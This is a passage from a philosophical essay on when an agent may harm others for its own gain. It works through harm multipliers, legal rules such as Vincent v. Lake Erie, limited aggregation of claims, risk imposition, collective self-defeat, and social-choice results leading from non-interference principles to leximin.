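|---|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 226 | the act could have some purpose besides harm | no limit | not under this rule |
| Dutch Civil Code, article 3:13 | *c* is not unreasonably out of proportion to *b* | probably above 1 | not under this rule |
| German Civil Code, section 228 | *c* is not out of proportion to *b* | probably above 1 | only if at fault for the danger |
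| Hand formula | *c* is no larger than *b* | 1 | no |
| German Civil Code, section 904 | *b* is disproportionately larger than *c* | well below 1 | yes |
| *Edwards* | *b* is grossly larger than *c* | well below 1 | no |

In these rules, *H* is above 1 only when the agent is using a right of its own or when the loser's property is the source of the danger. Ana's case is hard to place because she is using her own flat but also disturbing a man who has done nothing to her. If we treat the noise as a use of her property, the Dutch test might let her run the machine loudly. If we treat it as a harm she could take precautions against, Hand's formula limits her to the quiet setting.

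### Paying for a permitted harm

Even at the quiet setting, Ana's neighbour loses 6 so that Ana can gain 8. Whether she may cause this loss is a separate question from who should bear it, as the Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) clearly shows.

In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm came up, with winds of 50 miles an hour and rising. No tug could tow her away. The crew kept her tied to the dock and replaced each line as it broke or wore through, while the waves threw her against the dock and did $500 of damage to it. The court held that the crew had shown good judgment and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It still ordered the shipowner to pay the $500, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

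The court would have reached a different result if the storm alone had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the lines had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another boat. It compared the case to a crew taking a valuable cable lying on the dock. However justified the crew is in taking the cable, nobody would deny that the owner can recover its value.

Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis argued that the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it takes the risk of storms. He also pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had been strong enough to hold. It is odd for liability to depend on when the crew tied the strong ropes, but this is an objection to where the majority drew the line and does not affect the example of the cable. The argument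 about risk is better, because a dock owner can charge for storms in advance, though Ana's neighbour has no such contract with her.

Suppose for now that a given sum of money is worth the same to Ana as to her neighbour. Under Hand's formula, she uses the quiet setting and keeps her 8 while he bears the loss of 6, so she profits at his expense. The rule in *Vincent* prevents this by making her pay him 6, which leaves her with 2. She uses the quiet setting under this rule too, since the loud one would add 24 to her bill for an extra gain of 2.

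A stricter rule would let an agent cause the harm only if it compensates the loser. The argument for this rule is that full payment reduces *c* to 0, so the loser contributes nothing to someone else's gain. An agent who exaggerates its gain also has to back the claim with money. Nobody would need to choose a value for *H*, because an agent would go ahead only if the gain was worth the payment.

The objection is that the rich could buy permission to harm. If Ana is rich, money worth 30 to her neighbour might be worth only 3 to her. She could run the machine loudly, pay him and still be 7 better off. If she is poor and he is rich, a payment worth 6 to him might be worth 20 to her, and she could not use even the quiet setting. Her gain from the work and his lost sleep would be the same in both cases, but she could work only if she were rich.

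A defender of the condition can reply that a man who is fully compensated is no worse off and has nothing to complain about. This is fairly persuasive for a noisy night but much less so for a lasting injury, which money may not make up for. In either case, someone has to estimate the loss correctly. The neighbour also has no say. He could refuse an offer from Ana or ask for more, but under this condition she could spoil his night at a price someone else had set.

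A norm can avoid most of these problems by testing proportionality first, using the full value of *c* before any payment, and then requiring the agent to pay for any harm that passes the test. The rich Ana may not use the loud setting if it fails the test, unless her neighbour agrees to it. The poor Ana may use the quiet setting and pay when she can. The Minnesota court took this view when it said that a starving man may, without guilt, take food to stay alive but should pay for it once he is able to. Section 904 of the German code follows the same order, since the owner of the fence must first let Ana use it and may then claim compensation.

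The German code also prevents people from deliberately building on a neighbour's land without consent and paying for it afterwards. Under section 912, a neighbour who does not object in time must tolerate a building that crosses the boundary, in return for regular payments, but only if the builder did not cross it intentionally or through gross negligence.

Some permitted harms don't require compensation. Under Section 906, an owner can claim money for noise only if the noise is more than they can reasonably be expected to tolerate. A similar threshold would excuse the woman who holds up a driver while unloading her wardrobe from paying him, since working out what she owed would probably be more trouble than the delay.

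### What the law can tell us about morality

Legal rules are useful evidence because courts have applied them to real disputes, in which each side had reason to point out bad results. Judges also had to give reasons that would apply to later cases. The distinction between the burning shed and the fence has survived this kind of use, and so has the idea that a blameless agent may still have to pay compensation. Both therefore have more support than one person's intuition about a trolley problem.

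But legislators and judges also need rules that people can predict and courts can enforce. If courts had to weigh the benefit of every wall against the shade it cast, landowners could not be sure what they were allowed to build. Legislators might therefore choose a rule as narrow as section 226 even if they thought it wrong to build many of the walls it allows. Section 226 sets no limit on *H*, but this is only weak evidence that morality sets none. A man may act badly if he ruins his neighbour's garden by building a wall for a trivial benefit, even if the law allows it.

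*Edwards* may likewise be severe for reasons that do not apply to neighbours. Miners work where the owner sends them, and the owner is better able than they are to know the state of the roof. Someone who thinks these facts justify an *H* of 0.1 for mines need not accept the same figure for a noisy machine.

Courts also usually measure losses in money. The $500 in *Vincent* would have been the same whether the dock belonged to a struggling family or to a railway company, though the family would have lost far more wellbeing. A norm that measures *b* and *c* in wellbeing could therefore treat the two cases differently. Among these rules, only Hand's formula contains a definite number, so someone writing a norm can't simply copy the numbers from the law.

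## Losses spread over many people and losses only risked

The simple norm compares the agent's gain with the total loss to others, however that loss is divided. Suppose Ana gains 10 by running her machine and other people lose 30 in total. One neighbour might bear the whole loss by lying awake. Thirty people along the street might each lose 1, which is about as bad as a day's headache. Or the machine might make the lights flicker in 3,000 homes, and one person in each would lose 0.01. The ratio of loss to gain is 3 in every case, yet many people would say that the sleepless neighbour has a serious complaint and that nobody with a flickering light has much of one.

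To set aside Ana's permission to favour herself, suppose a caretaker has time for only one of two repairs. The first would let Ana work, which would gain her 10. The second would spare the other people their loss of 30. Each person has a claim to the repair that would help them. If they would all be equally badly off without it, the strength of each person's claim is the amount at stake for that person.

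### Three ways of weighing claims

Under full addition, which utilitarians use, the caretaker adds up the claims on each side and satisfies the larger total. He helps the others in all three versions, because 30 is more than 10. This method has troubling results when one person has a great deal to lose. If a death is a loss of 1,000 and a headache a loss of 1, full addition implies that the caretaker should let someone die to spare 1,001 people a headache.

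T. M. Scanlon holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if nobody could reasonably reject a principle forbidding it. He lets people object only on their own behalf, so nobody may add other people's losses to their own complaint. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. None of the viewers has a complaint nearly as strong as his, however many are watching, so the staff must free him at once.

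Comparing only single complaints also rules out adding up losses in cases where most people want to add them. As Van Gils points out, it commits Scanlon to saving one person from death no matter how many others will be completely paralysed as a result. The caretaker would have to help Ana rather than 30 people who lose 1 each, because her claim of 10 is larger than any one of theirs. Scanlon did not want to go that far, so he suggested that the numbers matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one, but he left relevance largely unexplained.

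Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this suggestion into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
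5. The agent should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A loss of 1 is exactly a tenth of Ana's 10, so it counts, and thirty such losses outweigh her claim. A loss of 0.01 is a thousandth of her 10, so the flickering lights do not count, however many homes they affect.

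| Who bears the loss of 30 | Full addition: whom to help | Strongest single complaint: whom to help | Relevant claims, threshold of a tenth: whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | the neighbour | the neighbour | the neighbour |
| 30 people, 1 each | the 30 | Ana | the 30 |
| 3,000 people, 0.01 each | the 3,000 | Ana | Ana |

Some evidence suggests that people share the pattern in the last column. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of mild headaches could. Another 31 per cent thought neither could, and 4 per cent thought both could. He accepts that the sample is unrepresentative, even of philosophers, because people interested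 in the topic were more likely to answer.

He also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials setting priorities for the Medicaid health programme ranked tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness. Daniel Hausman thinks people were moved by compassion for the dying. If so, the outrage doesn't show that they had a rule about relevance in mind.

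### How permissible self-interest sets the threshold

Voorhoeve derives the threshold from what people may do for themselves. He starts from two ways of treating people as equals. One gives equally strong claims equal weight, so two such claims matter twice as much as one. The other compares each person's claim with each competing claim, one pair at a time, to respect the fact that people live separate lives. From an impartial standpoint, the second always favours the strongest claim.

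But one can also compare claims from each person's own standpoint, with as much concern for oneself and as little for strangers as morality permits. A man who will become paraplegic unless he spends his own resources on treatment may treat himself, even if he could use them to cure a stranger's fatal illness instead. Someone who imagines being in his place can therefore sympathise with his wish to come first, and his claim is relevant to the stranger's. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so his claim would be irrelevant.

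On Voorhoeve's view, when one person faces death and many others face headaches, the people with headaches may not put themselves first, so everyone's permissible standpoint favours saving the life. When the many face paraplegia instead, each of them may put himself first, and so may the person who is dying. Voorhoeve lets the number of people on each side determine whom to save only when their permissible standpoints conflict in this way.

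The aid multiplier *M* determines whether someone may put a claim of *x* before a stranger's claim of *y*. The smaller claim is therefore relevant if *y* ≤ *M* × *x*, which makes the relevance threshold 1 / *M*, or a tenth when *M* is 10. If *M* were 1, only claims as strong as the strongest would count, which is close to Scanlon's comparison. If *M* were 1,000, a loss of 0.01 would just count against Ana's 10, and the claims of the 3,000 people with flickering lights would together outweigh hers.

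Raising *M* to make the duty to help less demanding therefore also lets smaller claims add up against a large one. If *M* rises with the stakes, each claim has its own threshold. With an *M* of 5, a headache worth 1 counts only against claims of up to 5. With an *M* of 20, the loss of someone's legs, worth 400, counts against claims of up to 8,000, which includes a life worth 1,000.

John Halstead objects that this rationale assumes what it should prove. A person with a headache may not put it before a stranger's life, but that matters only if we should compare claims one to one. Someone who thinks we should add up all the claims will say that we should compare a million headaches with one death. Voorhoeve replies that he assumes, rather than tries to justify, that one-to-one comparison has some merit alongside addition. He uses permissible self-interest to explain which departures from one-to-one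 comparison are especially serious. This reply is fair, but it gives utilitarians no reason to change their minds.

Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, objects that the rationale gives the wrong kind of reason. The caretaker allocating help is a third party, so the claimants' reasons of self-concern do not apply to him. His own legs are not at stake, and it is unclear why he should care that a claimant could permissibly save hers.

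An argument in Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* answers half of this objection. If a woman with a headache would not have been allowed to put herself before the dying man, even giving her own interests all the extra weight she may, she can hardly complain when an impartial rescuer doesn't put her first. That is a good reason to give her for ignoring her headache, but it doesn't explain why an impartial rescuer should add up the claims of people facing paraplegia on the ground that each would have been allowed to put themselves first.

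### Unequal claims on the same side

In all these examples, everyone on one side has the same claim. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, asks what happens when claims on the same side differ. The fourth step of the rule could then mean measuring a claim against the strongest claim on the other side or against the strongest claim on either side.

In this example, death is a loss of 1,000, severe impairment 101 and mild impairment 20, and the threshold is still a tenth. Severe impairment is therefore relevant to death, and mild impairment to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. The table shows the difference using two of Tomlin's cases, adapted to these figures. In each, rescuers can save either Group A or Group B.

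| Group A | Group B | Measured against the other side | Measured against the strongest claim on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 10 severe | save B (1,010 to 1,000) | save B (1,010 to 1,000) |
| 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, a billion mild | save A (1,020 to 1,010) | save B (1,010 to 1,000) |
| 100 mild | 10 severe | save A (2,000 to 1,010) | save A (2,000 to 1,010) |
| 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | save A (3,000 to 1,010) | save B (1,010 to 1,000) |

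On the first reading, the rescuers switch from B to A when one person with a mild impairment joins A and a billion such people join B. The one person's claim counts because it competes with claims to avoid severe impairments, while the billion claims don't count because they compete with a claim to avoid death. This breaks the principle that equal claims should have equal weight in the decision.

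The second reading avoids that result but fails in the last two rows. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save the hundred people in Group A when it learns that a dying person is with them. On this reading, the crew must turn round and save Group B instead, because the death makes the hundred mild impairments irrelevant. This breaks the principle that adding a claim to a group cannot make it less worth saving. Tomlin tries several other readings and fears that none can satisfy both principles.

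Kirsten Mann defends the first reading in *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2020). *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) adds an account of the moral reasons involved. On this account, a headache can be a reason to choose an option over saving a finger without being any reason to choose it over saving a life. The life "disables" the headache rather than outweighing it, so the headache has no weight in that comparison. If so, equal claims can differ in weight depending on which claims they compete with. The account makes the unequal treatment less arbitrary, but it is still hard to believe that one mild impairment should decide the choice when a billion on the other side cannot.

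Mann designed the account for choices among three or more options, where judging claims by their relevance can produce a circular ranking. Suppose a rescuer can save one life, prevent 100 serious injuries or prevent a million headaches. The injuries outweigh the life and the headaches outweigh the injuries, but the life outweighs the headaches because a headache is too minor to count against a life. Voorhoeve compares every claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole set of options, which excludes the headaches and makes preventing the injuries the best choice. On his view, if the dying person can no longer be saved, the rescuer must switch to preventing the headaches, even though she was never going to save that person.

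Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Someone with a spare room may live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker. If an old friend to whom he has promised the room asks for it, he may take in the asylum seeker instead, but he may no longer leave the room empty. The friend's request rules out an option even if the owner does not grant it. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, is not persuaded and suggests the circular pattern could require agents to bear unnecessary losses. The same pattern could also arise for Ana, who can choose between loud, quiet and off.

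### What survives of relevance

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, rejects any view on which a group can become less worth saving because it has gained more claims of a given strength than its rival. Both readings in the table fail this test, the first when the billion join B and the second when the dying person joins A.

Hart also thinks we can tolerate an odd result that arises when two choices are combined. Five lost limbs may outweigh one death, and 1,000 lost fingers may outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. But if we combine the two choices, we should prevent the death and the paraplegia rather than the loss of limbs and fingers. Hart argues that every view with limited addition must accept some such reversal, and compares it to football, where the side with the better player in each position can still lose to the better team.

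*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a fixed line instead of a comparison between claims. Claims above the line, such as those to life, limbs and even fingers, always count against one another. Claims below it, such as those against liver spots and hangovers, never count against claims above it. Hart's reversal depends on a lost finger counting against paraplegia but not against death, which a fixed line rules out. The proposal also implies that enough lost fingers outweigh a life, which many supporters of relevance want to deny.

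The doctoral thesis *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2026) continues to defend the idea that a claim's relevance depends on how it compares with other claims. It also answers critics who say that we can't trust intuitions about a million headaches because nobody can imagine so many. The judgment that no number of headaches outweighs a life still has able defenders, but the original rule of adding up relevant claims does not work reliably when claims on the same side differ.

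Most of this literature concerns whom to help, and Steuwer explicitly sets aside cases of harming. To use relevance in a proportionality norm, we would leave irrelevant losses out of *c* and then apply the harm multiplier. If *H* is 2 for small losses, Ana may cause losses of up to 20 in total. She could not go ahead if thirty people would lose 1 each, but she could if 3,000 people's lights would flicker, because those losses are irrelevant and *c* would be 0.

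The results are worse when the gain is larger. An investor who gains 1,000 from a building project could ignore every loss below 100, and so could keep a whole city awake at a loss of 30 per person. No life depends on the investor's gain, so the intuition about headaches doesn't support him. An author should therefore add up all the losses when the agent's gain is ordinary. Any limit on adding them should apply only when the agent stands to lose life or limb. The conflict between protecting one large claim and respecting many small ones also underlies a theorem by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden about social orderings.

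### Judging a risk before or after the fact

Suppose a worn cable in Ana's machine has a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire that would kill the family of three next door, a loss of 1,000 each. The expected loss is 1 per cent of 3,000, or 30. Suppose instead that the machine is certain to cut off the heating in one of 3,000 flats, a loss of 30 to the resident, but nobody can tell which flat it will be. Under the Hand formula, which multiplies a loss by its probability, both cases are equivalent to one certain night without sleep, which is also a loss of 30.

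| Case | Expected total cost | Largest expected loss to one person | Largest actual loss to one person | Chance that somebody suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour lies awake | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Heating fails in one of 3,000 flats | 30 | 0.01 | 30 | 100% |
| Fire next door | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

If we compare complaints one at a time, we have to decide whether a person's complaint is about the risk or the loss. If it is about the risk, the heating case resembles the flickering lights, because each resident has an expected loss of 0.01 beforehand. If it is about the loss, we consider the complaint of whoever ends up in the cold, and the case resembles that of the sleepless neighbour. With *H* at 1, Ana may run the machine on the first view but not on the second.

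Johann Frick defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. With another, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise escapes unharmed. If the second is the better gamble for every child, officials can justify it to each of them, though about a thousand will die. They could not justify a vaccine that was certain to fail in a thousand children whose names they already knew.

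Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm somebody, that person's complaint has its full strength even if we don't yet know who it is. On her view, the thousand deaths count as deaths, and the officials should choose the limp. This takes the eventual victims seriously, but it could forbid much of ordinary life. For example, an aircraft will almost certainly fall on someone who never flies eventually, and that person loses far more than any single passenger would lose by taking the train.

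Frick's view has the opposite weakness, because so much depends on what the agent knows. If a cheap test would reveal which children the second vaccine will fail, officials who want to use that vaccine have a reason not to run the test. The view also seems to allow a lottery that picks a few people for lethal medical experiments, provided the experiments improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person at the time, and nobody could justify the experiments to a person who had lost the lottery. Similarly, Ana would have to stop once she learned which flat was about to lose its heating.

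According to Tomlin, Michael Otsuka applies the idea of relevance to risk, denying that many people's low risks of death can add up to outweigh one person's certainty of serious harm. But if enough people bear the low risks, following such a rule can mean letting many people die to prevent one injury.

Some discount for probability is unavoidable. If a possible victim's complaint always had its full strength, even boiling a kettle would be ruled out, because it could injure someone. In the fire case, discounting a loss of 1,000 by the 1 per cent chance that anyone suffers it gives 10, which is also each person's expected loss beforehand. The two ways of judging differ most when somebody is likely to lose but each person's own chance of losing is small.

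An author who counts the expected total avoids much of this dispute, because the total is 30 in every row, but must still choose *H*. If *H* depends on the size of the expected loss, the family's 10 each might fall under the multiplier of 1 for a lost night's sleep. If it depends on how bad the fire would be, the multiplier of 0.1 for lasting injuries fits better. Ana could then impose an expected loss of at most 1, and would have to repair the cable until the chance of a fire was no more than 1 in 3,000. The stricter choice seems right, because otherwise a grave harm would count as minor whenever it was improbable enough.

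### Risks that people impose on one another

The legal scholar George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), looked instead at whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, and so do ordinary drivers on the same road. A pilot whose aircraft falls on a house has exposed the residents to a risk they did not impose on him. Fletcher argued that victims should be able to recover damages when the risk that harmed them was greater in degree than the risks they imposed in return and different in kind, unless the person who created it had an excuse.

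Imagine a block where each of the ten residents owns a machine like Ana's. Each machine is worth 10 to its owner and gives each of the other nine residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, an expected loss of 1. The risks are reciprocal, so on Fletcher's principle nobody owes anyone damages. If one resident gave up her machine, she would still face the risk from the other nine while imposing none, and could claim damages if one of their machines injured her.

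Reciprocity settles who should pay, but it is a poor test of whether to take the risk. In a block with twenty such residents, each gains 10 and has an expected loss of 19 from the other machines. The risks are still reciprocal, but each resident has an expected net loss of 9.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Social life would be impossible if that right had no exceptions, so he accepts an exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. The block of ten can meet this condition, because each resident gains 10 and expects to lose 9, but the block of twenty cannot.

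When the residents are alike, one person's total loss from everyone's machines equals the total loss that one machine causes everyone else. Hansson's condition therefore gives the same result here as a norm that adds up all the losses and sets *H* at 1. Comparing single complaints would allow the machines in both blocks, because each machine causes any one person a loss of only 1 and gives its owner a gain of 10. This is a further reason to add up small losses, whether certain or only risked.

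Residents are rarely all alike. In the block of ten, the woman who gave up her machine still expects to lose 9 and now gains nothing from the arrangement. Under Fletcher's principle, she would be paid only if she were injured. Under Hansson's condition, the others may keep exposing her to the risk only if the system also benefits her, perhaps through a rent reduction worth more than 9 to her.

It can be hard to say where a system begins and ends, but the benefits counted should come from the practice that creates the risk, or from payments tied to it. Otherwise a factory owner could excuse almost any risk by arguing that the people who breathe his fumes benefit from the economy as a whole. It also matters what the system is compared with. Suppose new wiring would cost each of the ten machine owners 2 and cut the danger to a tenth. Each would then gain 7.1 instead of 1. A resident could reasonably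 object to keeping the old wiring, even though it leaves her slightly better off than if nobody had a machine.

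## What follows when everyone acts on the norm

A proportionality norm applies to one act at a time, but people who share the norm will all act on it. Suppose each of the ten households on Ana's street owns a noisy machine. Running a machine gains its owner 10 and costs the other nine households 30 in total, or about 3.3 each. With *H* at 5, a gain of 10 can justify a cost of up to 50, so every household may run its machine. If they all do, nobody breaks the norm, but each household gains 10 from its own machine, loses 30 because of the other nine, and ends the night 20 worse off than if all the machines had stayed off.

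The same can happen in any group of people who are alike, as long as their losses add up. If each of *n* households gains *b* by imposing a total cost of *c* on the others, the losses come to *n* × *c*, so each household's share is *c* and it ends up with *b* − *c*. When *H* is above 1, the norm permits some acts that cost others more than *b*, and any such act leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. In the worst permitted case, each household has a net loss of (*H* − 1) × *b*. For a gain of 10, that is a loss of 10 if *H* is 2, 40 if *H* is 5 and 90 if *H* is 10. Only a multiplier of 1 or less prevents this, whatever the group's size.

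The aid multiplier has the same effect. Suppose each household has a jammed pump in its cellar and could spare the others losses totalling 30 by giving up an evening's work worth 10 to fix it. With *M* at 5, every household may leave its pump jammed, because 30 is less than five times 10. If they all do, each is 20 worse off than if they had all fixed their pumps.

A high multiplier for small nuisances is riskier than it looks, because people cause small delays far more often than serious harms. Allowing a woman to block the street while she unloads a wardrobe required an *H* of at least 1.5, because she gained 2 and the driver behind her lost 3. Someone who stops like this a hundred times a year, and waits behind others just as often, ends the year 100 worse off, which is a greater loss than three nights of sleep.

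Even an *H* of 1 can fail if the losses from separate machines aren't additive. Suppose one machine is enough to keep every other household awake, at a loss of 15 each, and more machines make the noise no worse. On the counterfactual baseline, every owner has the same excuse as Ana and the tenant above her, since the other machines would keep everyone awake anyway. Each household then gains 10 and loses 15. To prevent this, an author could compare the noisy night with a night when all the machines are off and divide the total loss of 150 among the ten owners. Each owner's share is 15, which is more than the gain of 10.

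### Collective self-defeat

Parfit's *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) raised this problem for ordinary morality in general. Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if there are cases in which people are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well if everyone successfully follows it than if nobody does. This can happen only if the theory gives different people different aims. Consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, so it cannot be self-defeating in this way.

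Parfit discusses parents' duties to their children. Suppose two parents can each spare either their own child a loss of 10 or the other's child a loss of 30. If both put their own child first, each child loses 30. If both help the other's child, each child loses only 10. A morality that tells parents to put their own children first therefore leaves both children 20 worse off here.

A proportionality norm is not self-defeating in quite this sense, because it permits people to pursue their own interests but doesn't require them to. The parents disobey if they help each other's children, but everyone on Ana's street can leave their machines off and still follow the norm. People want a permission because they intend to use it, though, so an author should expect most of the machines to be on. And if Ana owes it to her children to earn what she can, she may be in the same position as the parents.

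One reply is that the households on the street should agree on a joint limit, such as quiet hours. Each would give up 10 and be spared 30. If Scheffler is right about promises, a high *H* no longer permits any of them to break the agreement once they have made it.

Agreement is harder to reach among ten thousand drivers than among ten households, and harder when people's gains differ. Suppose one of the ten is a carpenter whose machine is worth 50 to him. With all the machines running, he is 20 better off than on a silent night, so he has no reason to sign a ban. The others could exempt him, and each would then lose about 3.3 instead of 20. An *H* of 1 would have produced the same arrangement without a meeting, because it rules out the nine machines worth 10 and allows the one worth 50.

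Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needs revising where it defeats itself. An author could keep a higher multiplier for rare acts and set it at 1 for the kinds of harm that many people do to one another. Agents will then be tempted to describe their acts narrowly so that they seem rare, for example as "running a lathe on Tuesdays" rather than "running a noisy machine at night". It is safer to group all acts that cause the same people the same sort of loss.

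The revised norm also has to cover people whose neighbours ignore it. If the other nine machines are running and Ana turns hers off, she spares the others 30 but loses another 10, and ends up 30 worse off than on a night when no machines run. If the norm excused her until most of the others complied, everyone could wait for somebody else to start.

Alternatively, one can accept the result. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) argues, against Parfit, that morality is sometimes collectively self-defeating in this way, as is every other interesting form of normativity. If so, a norm may be correct even though everyone does worse by following it.

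This is plausible for some very large sacrifices. Suppose everyone in a town is equally likely to have to choose one day between his own life and the lives of two strangers from the town. If people always save themselves, two die each time instead of one, so the permission doubles everyone's risk of dying in this way. Many people who think nobody has to die for two strangers would still think so after hearing this. The claim is much less plausible for noisy machines, where a lower multiplier would burden nobody much. Someone who writes a norm for a whole street is deciding what will happen when the whole street follows it, so he can hardly treat that as irrelevant.

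### Protecting individuals in a ranking of outcomes

People could avoid defeating one another's aims if they all worked from the same ranking of outcomes. Social choice theorists have studied how much such a ranking can protect individuals. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a little protection can conflict with unanimity. His example has one copy of a scandalous novel and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

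If each man decides whether he reads the book, the outcome where nobody reads it ranks above the one where the prude does, and the one where the lewd man reads it ranks higher still. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking is circular. This is called the liberal paradox.

Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, start from a different idea, also inspired by Mill, that society should not penalise people for changes in their situation that affect nobody else. An outcome *u* is a list of everyone's levels of wellbeing, and *u* ≻ *v* means that society strictly prefers *u* to *v*. Suppose that *u* ≻ *v*, and that the level of one person, *i*, then changes in both outcomes while everyone else's stays as it was. Call the new outcomes *u′* and *v′*, and suppose that *i* is better off in *u′* than in *v′* (*u′ᵢ* > *v′ᵢ*).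 Three principles restrict how society may rank *u′* and *v′*.

| Principle | Which changes it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Interference | *i*'s level rises in both outcomes or falls in both | not *v′* ≻ *u′* |
| Harm Principle | *i*'s level falls in both | *u′* ≻ *v′* |
| Weak Harm Principle | *i*'s level falls in both | not *v′* ≻ *u′* |

Suppose Ana's building has to decide whether to allow her machine. With Ana's wellbeing listed first and her neighbour's second, the outcome is (40, 60) if the machine is allowed and (30, 65) if it is banned. A society that adds up wellbeing prefers to allow it, by 100 to 95. Then Ana carelessly ruins most of her tools. The outcomes are now (20, 60) and (18, 65), and the same society prefers the ban, by 83 to 80. All three principles rule out this switch, since the accident hurt only Ana and she is still better off with the machine.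 The Harm Principle also rules out society becoming indifferent between allowing and banning the machine.

The argument for the principles is that Ana has already suffered a loss, and a switch against her would punish her further. But there is a good reason to switch, because the machine used to gain her 10 and now gains her 2, while it still costs her neighbour 5. A proportionality norm with *H* at 1 would also change its verdict. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, accept that the Weak Harm Principle ignores the size of gains and losses. They reply that it is meant to express protection from interference, for which comparing sizes is irrelevant. That describes the principle fairly, but a principle that ignores these sizes is a poor guide to acts that cost other people something.

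### Why full Non-Interference produces a dictator

Under weak Pareto, society prefers one outcome to another if everybody is better off in the first. In *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (2013), Mariotti and Veneziani prove that any social ordering that satisfies both weak Pareto and Non-Interference has a dictator, meaning a person whose gain always decides the ranking, whatever happens to everyone else.

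Ana's original case helps to explain why. The outcome was (30, 60) with the machine on and (20, 90) with it off. Suppose society prefers the machine on. If something then lowers Ana's levels to 10.01 with the machine on and 10 with it off, Non-Interference forbids society to prefer it off, although she now gains only 0.01 and her neighbour still loses 30. If society originally prefers the machine off instead, a change in the neighbour's levels could leave him losing just 0.01 from the noise, and society still could not prefer the machine on, although Ana would gain 10.

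Call it a conflict when one of them is better off in one outcome and the other is better off in the alternative. Suppose Ana wins the conflict over the machine, so society prefers (30, 60) to (20, 90), and her neighbour wins another, so society prefers (4, 50) to (5, 40). These two preferences lead to a contradiction:

1. Lower Ana's levels in the first conflict to 4.9 and 4.1. By Non-Interference, (4.9, 60) must be at least as good as (4.1, 90).
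2. Both people are better off at (5, 61) than at (4.9, 60), and both are better off at (4.1, 90) than at (4, 89). By weak Pareto, society must therefore prefer (5, 61) to (4, 89).
3. Raise the neighbour's levels in the second conflict from 50 and 40 to 89 and 61. By Non-Interference, society must not prefer (5, 61) to (4, 89).

Similar steps work for any other pair of conflicts, so whoever wins one conflict must win them all. Somebody must win at least one, because otherwise society would rank both (1, 1) and (2, 2) equal to (3, 0), even though both people are better off at (2, 2) than at (1, 1).

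If Ana were the dictator, she would have no limit on *H*, and her neighbour's limit would be 0. Alcantud's *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams* shows that there need not be a dictator if society has infinitely many members, such as an endless series of generations, but this doesn't help with a street, which has finitely many residents.

### From the Harm Principle to leximin

Non-Interference is possible without a dictator if it covers only losses, but the consequences are still surprising. In *‘Non-interference’ implies equality* (2009), Mariotti and Veneziani combine the Harm Principle with two standard conditions, anonymity (it makes no difference who occupies which level) and strong Pareto (an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses). Together these imply leximin, the ranking that gives priority to the worst-off person. Lombardi and colleagues later proved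 that the Weak Harm Principle is enough, as long as society can rank every pair of outcomes.

The proof is easiest to follow through Hammond Equity, a condition named after the economist Peter Hammond. It applies when two outcomes differ only for two people, *i* and *j*, and

*uᵢ* < *vᵢ* < *vⱼ* < *uⱼ*

Hammond Equity requires the more equal outcome, *v*, to be at least as good as *u*. Under this condition, a poor person's rise from 10 to 11 could outweigh a rich person's fall from 90 to 12. Hammond showed in 1976 that combining it with anonymity and strong Pareto yields leximin.

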